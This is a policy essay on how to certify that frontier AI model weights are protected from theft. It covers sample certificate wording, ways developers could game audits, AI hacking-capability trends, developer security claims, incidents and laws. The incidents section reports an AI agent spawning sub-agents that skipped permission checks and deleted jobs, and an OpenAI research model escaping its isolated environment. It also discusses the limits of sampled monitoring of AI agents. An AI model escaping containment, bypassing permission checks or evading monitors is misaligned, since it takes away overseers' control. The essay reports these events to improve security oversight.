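> We examined how [developer] protected the weights of [model] from 1 January to 30 June 2027. Our examination covered every copy in Annex A, including checkpoints and backups, and every system and supplier through which a person could reach one. In our judgement, an attacker of class OC3 would have had at most a one-in-five chance of copying these weights during that period. OC3 here means ten experienced professionals with six months and $1 million, or one employee with access to the training cluster. No test can measure this chance directly, so Annex B gives our argument and estimates. We audited all 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set, and 251 operated throughout the period. Annex C describes the other 11. In the first of two attack tests, in February, five testers who began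 with a researcher's account moved the whole dummy file to an outside server within three weeks. The developer then redesigned its backup system. In the second test, from April to June, six different testers had the same starting access, the first team's report and one administrator's password, but did not move any part of the file out. We relied on [cloud provider]'s own audit report and did not test its staff. We assumed that no two weight custodians would conspire and that the developer disclosed all its copies. This certificate does not cover tampering, stolen know-how, imitation of the model through its public service, or attackers stronger than OC3. It lapses on [date], or earlier if a change listed in Annex D occurs. [Developer] selected us and paid us [amount].

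Most readers will quote the second paragraph, so it includes the attacker, the odds and a statement that the odds are a judgement. Its claim about the whole period is false as written, because the developer failed its first test in February and five people had a working route until the redesign. An honest assessor would have to start the period in April, after the redesign, or refuse to sign. Readers could not have noticed the error if the certificate had left out the test dates.

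Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The certificate's main text could likewise be public and its annexes confidential, because the annexes would help a thief but the numbers and dates in the main text would not.

### Ways to abuse it

A developer that wants a favourable certificate can narrow its scope, for instance by submitting the servers that run its public chatbot and leaving out the research cluster. Every statement in the certificate would still be true despite the omission. The wording above makes this harder by basing the scope on the copies of the weights.

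It can also soften the rules for testers. NRC staff plan to limit how many features of the design-basis threat one mock attack can combine, using a points system that the industry is developing. They will also stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings. There are fair reasons to drop these tactics, since little can be learned from a badly simulated attack and other inspections will still cover those openings. But the plant then passes a test against less than the full threat. If a developer forbids testers to phish its executives, the certificate should list phishing of executives as untested.

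Less demanding checks can also make the record look better. The NRC's inspectors reported 48 per cent fewer problems in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent. The agency attributes the drop in reported problems largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity, and to its move towards inspections focused on the greatest risks. From June 2025, it also told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant performed badly. An outsider can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

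Developers may leave failed tests unreported. Suppose testers have an even chance of stealing the dummy file. A developer that secretly runs three independent tests and shows the assessor only the best result has an 87.5 per cent chance of presenting a test without a theft, since 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The assessor should therefore require the developer to register each test before it begins, and the certificate should state how many tests were run and how many ended in theft. The NRC has long published totals while keeping details of each plant's weaknesses secret. Its staff expect the annual report to stop including those totals, because inspectors will no longer rate exercises as effective or ineffective.

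The last abuse is preparing for the test instead of for thieves. Defenders who know that the dummy file is called "model-final-test" can set a special alarm on it, and if the same team returns every spring with the same tools, they have a year to block those tools. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from this kind of gaming. An assessor can change the team and let the testers start on any day within six months. If she finds an alarm that covers the dummy but none of the real checkpoints, she should disregard the detection times and run the test again.

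## How long a certificate stays valid

The sample certificate above expires on a fixed date, or sooner if a change listed in its annex occurs. A certificate goes out of date as the developer's system changes, the weights become more valuable, and attackers improve. An assessor has to account for all three when choosing the date and writing the list.

Suppose an assessor signs a certificate in January, and in March the developer copies a checkpoint to a second cluster, rented from a new cloud company. Her findings about January are still true, but a thief can now target a site she never inspected. Staff turnover makes the certificate outdated more slowly. If 100 people can access the weights and the developer replaces two of them a month, then after a year the assessor will not have checked the vetting of about a fifth of the people with access.

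A model's value determines who tries to steal it. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as developers approach automated AI research, states will have strong incentives to steal the models that do this research. A certificate's claim that a model is secure against criminal gangs can then stay true even though a state has become the more likely thief. A model also usually loses value once a better one appears, so a certificate that names one model may end up covering old weights rather than the ones thieves want.

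Attackers can become more capable without moving up a class in RAND's classification, because the same ten people with $1 million can do more with better tools.

### A date or an event

A fixed term is easy to enforce because anyone can check whether a certificate has expired. FedRAMP, for example, gave services in its first 20x pilot a 12-month authorisation. But if a certificate is renewed each January, a cluster that opens in March could go unexamined until the following January, and a developer that has changed very little would still have to pay for a full audit.

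Event triggers avoid both problems, but someone has to notice the event and report it. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to a cloud service as follows:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Replacing a database with a similar one | Give notice within 10 business days of finishing |
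| Transformative | Changing the company that supplies the computers | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and within 5 of finishing |
| Change of certification class | Moving from Moderate to High | Get a new assessment |

The provider classifies its own changes and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see. In an emergency, it can make the change first and send the notices afterwards.

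These rules protect government customers' data, so they fit model weights badly. Adding a model to an AI service that FedRAMP has already approved is an adaptive change, as long as no customer data reaches a new service. A developer could therefore load its most valuable model onto certified servers and tell its customers two weeks later. A certificate for weights should treat that as a major event. Its annex might look like this:

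| Event | New audit | New attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights move to a new site, cluster or supplier | Yes, of the new location | Yes, starting from there |
| New system for approving access or storing keys | Yes | Yes |
| New model that a stronger class of attacker would want | Yes, against a higher level | Yes, with stronger testers |
| Merger, or many more people with access | Yes, of access lists and vetting | Only if the audit finds problems |
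| Published flaw in equipment that guards the weights | Only to confirm the repair | Yes, of the repaired part |
| Theft or near-theft at this developer | Yes | Yes |
| Theft elsewhere by a new method | No | Yes, with that method |
| Much better attack tools | No | Yes |
| Ordinary patches and single hires | No | No |

A developer has an incentive to report a big change as a small one to avoid paying for another audit. At renewal, the assessor should compare the reported changes with purchase orders and network records, and withdraw the certificate if the developer hid a new cluster.

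A certificate also needs an expiry date, in case nobody reports anything. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment every year for all but the lowest class, even if nothing has changed. Under FedRAMP's older rules, Rev5, assessors check a fixed list of controls every year and all the others at least once every three years. Any control that failed must be included in the next assessment. This schedule would be sensible for weights too, with the inventory of copies and the approval log checked every year.

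### Checking controls every few days

Under FedRAMP's new programme, 20x, the cloud provider's own software continuously checks most controls. The checks follow FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), which are short statements of what should be true. One is that the provider keeps reviewing whether its machines limit incoming and outgoing traffic. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from 60 indicators to 46, but notes that more than 150 other rules also apply.

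For the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required checks on machines at least every seven or three days, depending on the level, and checks on everything else at least every three months. Providers had to treat a failed check, or a breakdown in the checking process itself, as a vulnerability. Assessors examined whether the checks worked and covered everything, but FedRAMP made the approval decision and assessors could not recommend for or against it. An assessor who hoped to be hired again therefore could not favor the provider by recommending approval.

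The rules now in force require providers to show that a security measure exists and that it works. For example, a provider that says its firewall blocks certain traffic must show that the firewall rule exists and that the traffic is being blocked. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots.

The programme left its pilot stage in 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions for the second pilot and granted the first authorisations on 6 March. In May, it replaced its Low, Moderate and High tiers with Classes B, C and D, and in June it released the full rules. Applications for Classes B and C opened on 31 August, according to Schellman (2026). FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on 2 November. By then, it had published only proposed requirements for a pilot of Class D,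 which succeeds the High tier that RAND lists for SL4. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones stay active until at least the end of 2028.

Some of FedRAMP's new rules would suit a certificate for weights. An applicant's first package must show the state of its service as checked within the previous seven days, whereas METR's auditor signed an opinion about a date four and a half months earlier. FedRAMP's public marketplace logs each product's certification history and can mark a product as certified but "in remediation", so a buyer can see its current status as well as its status at signing. Providers must also report incidents within deadlines that range from 15 minutes, for serious incidents in Class D, to one business day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

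Automated checks are good at detecting that someone has switched off encryption, given an account too many rights or changed a firewall rule. If a setting goes wrong at a random moment, a check every three days detects it after a day and a half on average, and a yearly audit after six months. The shorter delay helps a lot against a thief who needs weeks to find the gap, but much less against one who is already inside and can send the weights out within hours.

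Software misses many of the same problems as an audit of the approval log, such as a bribed approver, a forgotten copy of the weights or a backup administrator who can restore them alone. An intruder who controls the checking system can also make it report that all is well. Several of FedRAMP's indicators need human judgement, including those on executive support and on whether staff training works.

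### How fast AI systems are learning to hack

None of these checks measures attackers' progress, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried to measure one part of it. AISI gives AI models self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. For over a third of the tasks, it timed experts doing them. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

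In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether these results marked a new, faster trend.

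The tasks had become too easy to show the limits of what these models could do. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks doubles every 4.2 months. The firm Lyptus Research tested hacking with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50 per cent success rate, so its horizons are not directly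 comparable with AISI's.

AISI also built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had failed, so an assessor who watches only for new product names could miss a jump in ability. These results date from the spring of 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

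### What a year does to the claim

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. Over the life of a twelve-month certificate, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 if it doubles every 8 months, or about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

| Time since the test | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
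| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 36 months | 23 times | 202 times |

If models can reliably do one-hour tasks when the assessor signs the certificate, they could do tasks of about three to six hours by the time it expires. The last row covers the three years that EU banks can wait between attack tests, which is too long to rely on the trend.

A factor of 5.9 in task length does not make theft 5.9 times as likely. AISI's ranges have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. A real theft also takes many steps. If it took ten, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, with one try at each. With two independent tries at each, it would be 0.96¹⁰, or 66 per cent. An attacker can retry without limit on an undefended network, but good defenders may close the attacker's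 account after the first conspicuous failure.

Some obstacles to theft have little to do with hacking skill. Better hacking software can't send the weights out any faster than a hardware cap on outgoing data allows. It also can't physically enter a guarded vestibule, though it might help an attacker write a persuasive message to the guard.

In other ways, AISI's figures understate the danger. To compare results over time, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and gave it only simple supporting software. In the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks the models would have done better with more. A thief with a large budget can also run many copies at once.

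So the assessor can't put the growth factor straight into a certificate, but she can work out how far the risk could rise before her claim fails. In the worked claim for OC3, she estimated the chance of theft through a stolen login at 6 per cent and through all routes at 18 per cent, against a limit of 20. If better tools raised the first figure to 12 per cent, the total would be 24 per cent and the claim would fail, although nothing at the developer had changed. Even a rise to 9 per cent would bring the total to 21. Because the margin is so small, she should have the attack test repeated after about six months, or as soon as a much stronger hacking model appears. The certificate should also state which AI tools the testers used, because a team of "ten professionals with $1 million" will be more capable next year.

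### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use these models too. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with them, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on doing so. A frontier developer is especially well placed, because it has its best model before anyone else and can give it source code that an outside thief has never seen. OpenAI's campaign against its own systems is an example.

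The developer's head start lasts only until criminals get a comparable model, and AISI expects that access to today's restricted abilities may spread. If criminals get one nine months after the developer does, the developer has that long to find and fix the weaknesses the model could reveal. A developer that needs a year for repairs gains little. An assessor could ask when the developer first ran its newest model against its own defences, and for a list of the weaknesses it found that are still unfixed.

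### What cannot wait for renewal

Some defences, such as the buildings and chips in the SL5 draft, take too long to build to be added when a certificate is renewed. If a chip takes three years to arrive, its designers must choose protections against attackers whose tools will have gone through between four and eight more doublings, based on AISI's two rates.

Buildings and chips also change less often than account lists, so an assessor could give each kind of evidence its own expiry date. She might inspect walls and vestibules every three years or after building work, and accept a laboratory's report on an accelerator until the developer buys a different one or someone publishes a new physical attack on it. Access settings would need checking every few days. If she expects that by 2029 she will require accelerators that block access from their own host, she has to tell the developer now,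 while it can still order them.

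## What developers claim and what outsiders have found

Frontier developers describe how they protect their weights mainly in safety policies that they write themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all have such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that in every policy METR studied, developers promise to secure the weights against more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous.

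An outsider could hardly tell whether a developer had broken such a general promise. Outsiders can check a promise when the developer names the attackers it means to stop, lists its controls and publishes the results of attacks on those controls. Anthropic has done the first two, at least in part.

### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

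| Once models can | Anthropic's own plan | Its advice on security for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3, or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
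| Automate AI research | "Moonshot" research into security, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused to improve its security while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. So Anthropic states the level of security that a dangerous model would probably need, but commits itself to a lower one. However, if it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

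The policy commits Anthropic to keep to the descriptions of protections in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, or to report noteworthy departures from them. An assessor, or anyone else, can therefore compare the controls in one report with those in the next.

### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model did not require these protections, but Anthropic expected that models it was about to release might. The standard includes measures that make models harder to misuse and their weights harder to steal.

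Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises Anthropic's current claim that ASL-3 should stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The claim excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that can combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet keep those two groups out.

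RAND's third class of attacker includes an insider who already has significant access. If Anthropic counts such a person as "sophisticated", it could keep its ASL-3 promise without meeting SL3.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights. Two people must approve access, and a cap limits how much data can leave. Only approved programs may run, and only on approved devices, and staff log in with hardware security keys. Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and the system blocks privileged operations from network locations that Anthropic has not approved. The other controls restrict where in cloud storage files may go, divide the network into segments, and monitor it centrally for unusual activity.

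This is a sensible list against criminals, since most of the controls make a stolen password less useful. The two-person rule is the main obstacle for a dishonest employee, and the cap is the last one for anyone who reaches the file. A reader would also need the cap's rate and the file's size to work out how many days a theft would take.

But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and rud.is notes that the public version does not identify which six. If the six were a random selection, there would be a 13 per cent chance (4/10 × 3/9) that neither the two-person rule nor the cap has a caveat. A caveat could be trivial, or it could allow an emergency account that needs no second approval.

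Publishing the caveats might help a thief, but an outsider could review the unredacted report instead. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when both a model can automate AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can also request a review. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

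Even a full review might not test the security claim rigorously. Under the policy, reviewers should have experience evaluating models for dangerous abilities, but they may know little about breaking into networks. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that check does not cover how well they worked.

External reviewers can disagree with the company. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in that section of its February report. A similar review of the weight-security appendix would be more useful to a customer than the list of ten controls.

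### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic also keeps its weights on other companies' computers. It says that using more computing providers gives thieves more places to attack, because some providers have better security than others. A cloud company may also be building a competing model, and corporate spies are among the attackers that ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

This led to a public argument about these providers' staff and executives. One critic argued that hundreds of people have the opportunity and motive to get at Anthropic's weights, and that many of them work for other firms with different interests. Calling these people "sophisticated insiders" excludes them from the claim, which the critic did not think a reader of the policy would expect.

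The policy can also be read as not counting a provider's employees as insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, covers suppliers and third-party environments separately from Anthropic's own workforce. It requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the criteria even on a partner's systems, whose safeguards may differ.

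If providers' staff count as outsiders, Anthropic has to show that they cannot copy the weights. If they count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic can keep its promise without showing this, but the promise offers less assurance.

The argument was partly about what counts as access. A technician may be allowed to run a machine that holds weights but not to copy them to another machine or work on them without leaving a log. The critic accepted that such unlogged work would be a breach even by someone with legitimate access. An assessor might settle the matter by finding out whether the provider ever holds an unencrypted copy, then giving testers a real technician's account and checking whether they can take a dummy file without anyone noticing.

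### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at Critical, it must also minimize them sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Critical rule makes more sense for theft, because a thief can take a checkpoint months before any customer sees the model.

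A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. Management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, so OpenAI both has to meet the requirement and decides what counts as meeting it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the same approach to particular legal duties.

GPT-6 Astra triggered the stricter rule. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities.

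Of those two conditions, the controls on internal work matter more for protecting the weights. A limit on who may use the hacking abilities does not stop a thief, who would run a stolen copy without the limit. An assessor should ask for a list of those controls and the date each one first applied to every Astra checkpoint. Any checkpoint from before August predates OpenAI's stronger controls, and someone may have copied it to a machine that they do not cover.

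OpenAI had been tightening its security for some time before Astra. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, cites sources inside the company who said that OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet and required staff to scan a fingerprint to enter some rooms. They said that, to protect weights, it blocked every internet connection it had not specifically approved. It also limited who could know about new work. Employees developing the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

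These controls are fairly strict, but a rule that blocks everything by default can still fail if one of its exceptions is unsafe. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated environment through one badly configured service.

### The ratings of December 2026

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. The Greek news site Protothema attributes the information to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Accounts of the report do not say who carried out the assessments or how. Reuters could not verify the story independently, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

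Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, also cites named sources. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that the developers could do much more and that someone should require them to.

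Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that companies and governments had to work on this together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In the replies these outlets reported, neither company disputed the rating or offered a test result to counter it.

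The rating is hard to interpret without the method, because "at SL3" can refer either to RAND's list of measures or to the likely outcome of an attack. RAND did not publish its detailed set of 262 controls for SL3 until 25 August, so anyone who finished an assessment before then had only the short 2024 lists. "Slightly below" is just as unclear, since it does not show which measures are missing.

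Headlines focused on Chinese hackers, but Anthropic had already said in August that it could not stop the most capable states, so on that point the ratings only match its own account. The rating of "slightly below" SL3 should worry customers more, because SL3 concerns criminals and ordinary insiders, and Anthropic claims it can stop the criminals. Its exclusion of sophisticated insiders might explain the rating, though the published accounts don't include a reason.

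Rosen said stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the companies' work on their models. She also thinks the companies need the government's classified threat assessments and its security specialists.

The story appeared the same week the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some forms of encryption, although US officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Such discoveries are know-how, which a security rating for weights does not cover.

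### Earlier judgements

Outsiders criticized developers' security before anyone applied RAND's scale. Researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the researchers judged some leading developers' protection against espionage to be pitiful, but would not link problems to particular companies because that could expose their sources.

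Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the most advanced American research was still critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage. His main point was that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. This supports starting early, but it does not show how well any one developer protects its weights today.

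The ratings of "pitiful" in 2024 and "at or slightly below SL3" in 2026 came from different people using different standards, and neither group published its method, so the difference between the ratings is not a measure of progress.

The main claims differ in how much support they have in public:

| Claim | Public support | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in general: security will rise as models become more dangerous | Neither controls nor tests | Whether the developer later names an attacker and its controls |
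| Anthropic: ASL-3 covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Controls, six of them with hidden caveats | Whether the next Risk Report lists the same ten |
| Anthropic: no frontier developer can stop the most capable states | Neither, but the company gains little by admitting it | Whether independent assessors agree |
| OpenAI: its safeguards are enough for a Critical model | An internal judgement | The wording of the framework, and any later change to it |
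| OpenAI: several layers protect its models | Controls, and attacks by its own AI agents | Public records of some flaws that the agents found |
| Financial Times: both companies are at or slightly below SL3 | Assessments by an unknown method | Very little until someone names the assessor |
| Rosen: neither company is fully at SL3 | Her study of their practices | Which measures she thinks are missing, if she will list them |

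The ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they give no basis for judging whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is better or worse. Customers of those three could start by asking which attackers each company claims to stop.

### What incidents have revealed

The clearest known weight leaks are still the two RAND cited, a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Recent incidents at Anthropic provide some evidence about whether its controls work as described, though none involved stolen weights.

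Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took weights or reached the company's core networks. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026, but then responded quickly, containing it within 90 minutes and closing the route the same day.

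Access to a model can also help someone imitate it through distillation. Thezvi considered this the most likely danger in this case, and ASL-3's controls on the weight file would not stop it.

The second case involved a filter meant to block dangerous requests about biology. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from these labelling companies without the filter. This traffic comprised about 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the filter also switched off the record of what it would have flagged. Anthropic later used a model to search the retained transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

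An auditor of weight security should study this failure, even though it did not involve the security of weights. Anthropic believed the control was in place, and published a Risk Report in February while the filter was off for this traffic. An auditor who checked only the log would have seen no flagged requests and might have taken that as a good sign. Sending a harmless test request through every route and checking whether the filter blocked it could have revealed the problem. The same method would show whether the two-person rule applies to every system that holds weights.

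A third incident happened closer to the weights, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and nothing monitored them. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its automated log review still does not cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

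The damage these agents did exposed them, but a thief who copies a file has no reason to delete anything and would leave no such damage. Where Anthropic monitors AI activity, it often checks only a sample, such as 0.2 per cent of one broad category of internal requests in which models use tools. If a hijacked agent made 100 such requests and the sampling were random, the monitor would have an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 requests, the chance would be 86 per cent. The monitor would also have to flag what it checked as suspicious. Other protections, such as the cap on outgoing data, do not depend on sampling.

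Anthropic let a METR employee attack this monitoring for three weeks in February and March 2026. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, which is only partly reassuring because the company still describes simple ways to switch off the monitoring. This was a real outside test with a published outcome, but it targeted the system that watches AI agents, and the tester did not try to steal the weights.

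## What laws require and who could certify

A test like METR's happens only if the developer agrees. As of December 2026, the main rules for frontier AI mostly require developers to describe their security, and some also require specific controls or an audit. None clearly requires a developer to let outsiders try to steal its weights.

| Rule | Binding? | Description of security | Controls | Outside audit | Attack test |
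|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An optional way to meet a binding law | To the regulator | A detailed list | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate", possibly by the developer's own staff |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | To the public | The developer's choice | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | To the public | The developer's choice | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | To the public | The developer's choice | Every year from 2028 | None specified |
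| White House accord | No | To the company's board | The developer's choice, with minimum standards due in January 2027 | Yes | None specified |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can meet them by following a voluntary code. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", taking into account the models' current and expected capabilities. A signatory could hardly exclude all insiders, but it is unclear from the code whether it may exclude "sophisticated" ones, as Anthropic does.

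The Code then lists controls for signatories, who keep a registry of every device and location where they store weights, encrypt the stored copies, and recheck who has access at least every six months. They also screen staff, look for signs of tampering in training data, and confine models to prevent them from copying themselves elsewhere. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies this to the EU's AI Office. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

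The testing provisions are looser. The Code calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" but does not require an outside team. It also calls for regular independent reviews, but their stated purpose is to validate the defences "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a large security department could argue that its own experts are good enough.

Signatories normally have to send the AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market. The report explains how their defences meet the goal and how far those defences match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance regime, but a regulator may now read reports that compare developers' defences with them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August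 2026. Enforcement can include requests for information and model recalls.

### American statutes

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must address how the developer keeps people inside or outside the company from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. The sensible reading of that phrase includes the weights of a model that customers use over the internet, since the product has been released but its weights have not.

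The law requires developers to describe these practices but sets no level that the practices must reach. The list also includes the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and a developer that uses none could presumably say so. Developers must update the framework at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The statute's findings state that the legislature intended "to create more transparency" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

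New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same template. Cooley (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance programme. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a developer based outside a state still falls under its law if users there have access to its models.

Illinois went further in 2026. Its SB 315 has a similar item on weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds an annual independent audit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. They evaluate "substantial compliance" with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which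 include certain kinds of unauthorised access to weights, but they can only report thefts they have noticed.

If a developer's framework promises to encrypt stored weights and review access every quarter, an Illinois auditor could check both promises. But if the framework does not mention two-person approval, an auditor who measures the company against that framework would not report its absence. SOC 2 reports have the same weakness, because the company also writes its own controls. "Substantial" compliance is also a problem, because a company can keep 99 of 100 promises and lose its weights through the one it broke. The required expertise, as with Anthropic's external reviewers, is in model safety, not network security.

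Two California bills from 2025 dealt with assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors. Neither bill, in that form, set a test for weight security.

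Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and to apply them to contractors. The section requires controls, and it doesn't apply to developers that don't sell to the department.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. As quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), the accord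 has the outside auditor or evaluator assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

These controls concern what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems they shouldn't. The four promises do not mention theft of weights, so an auditor could approve every control without asking who can copy the weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and no testing method.

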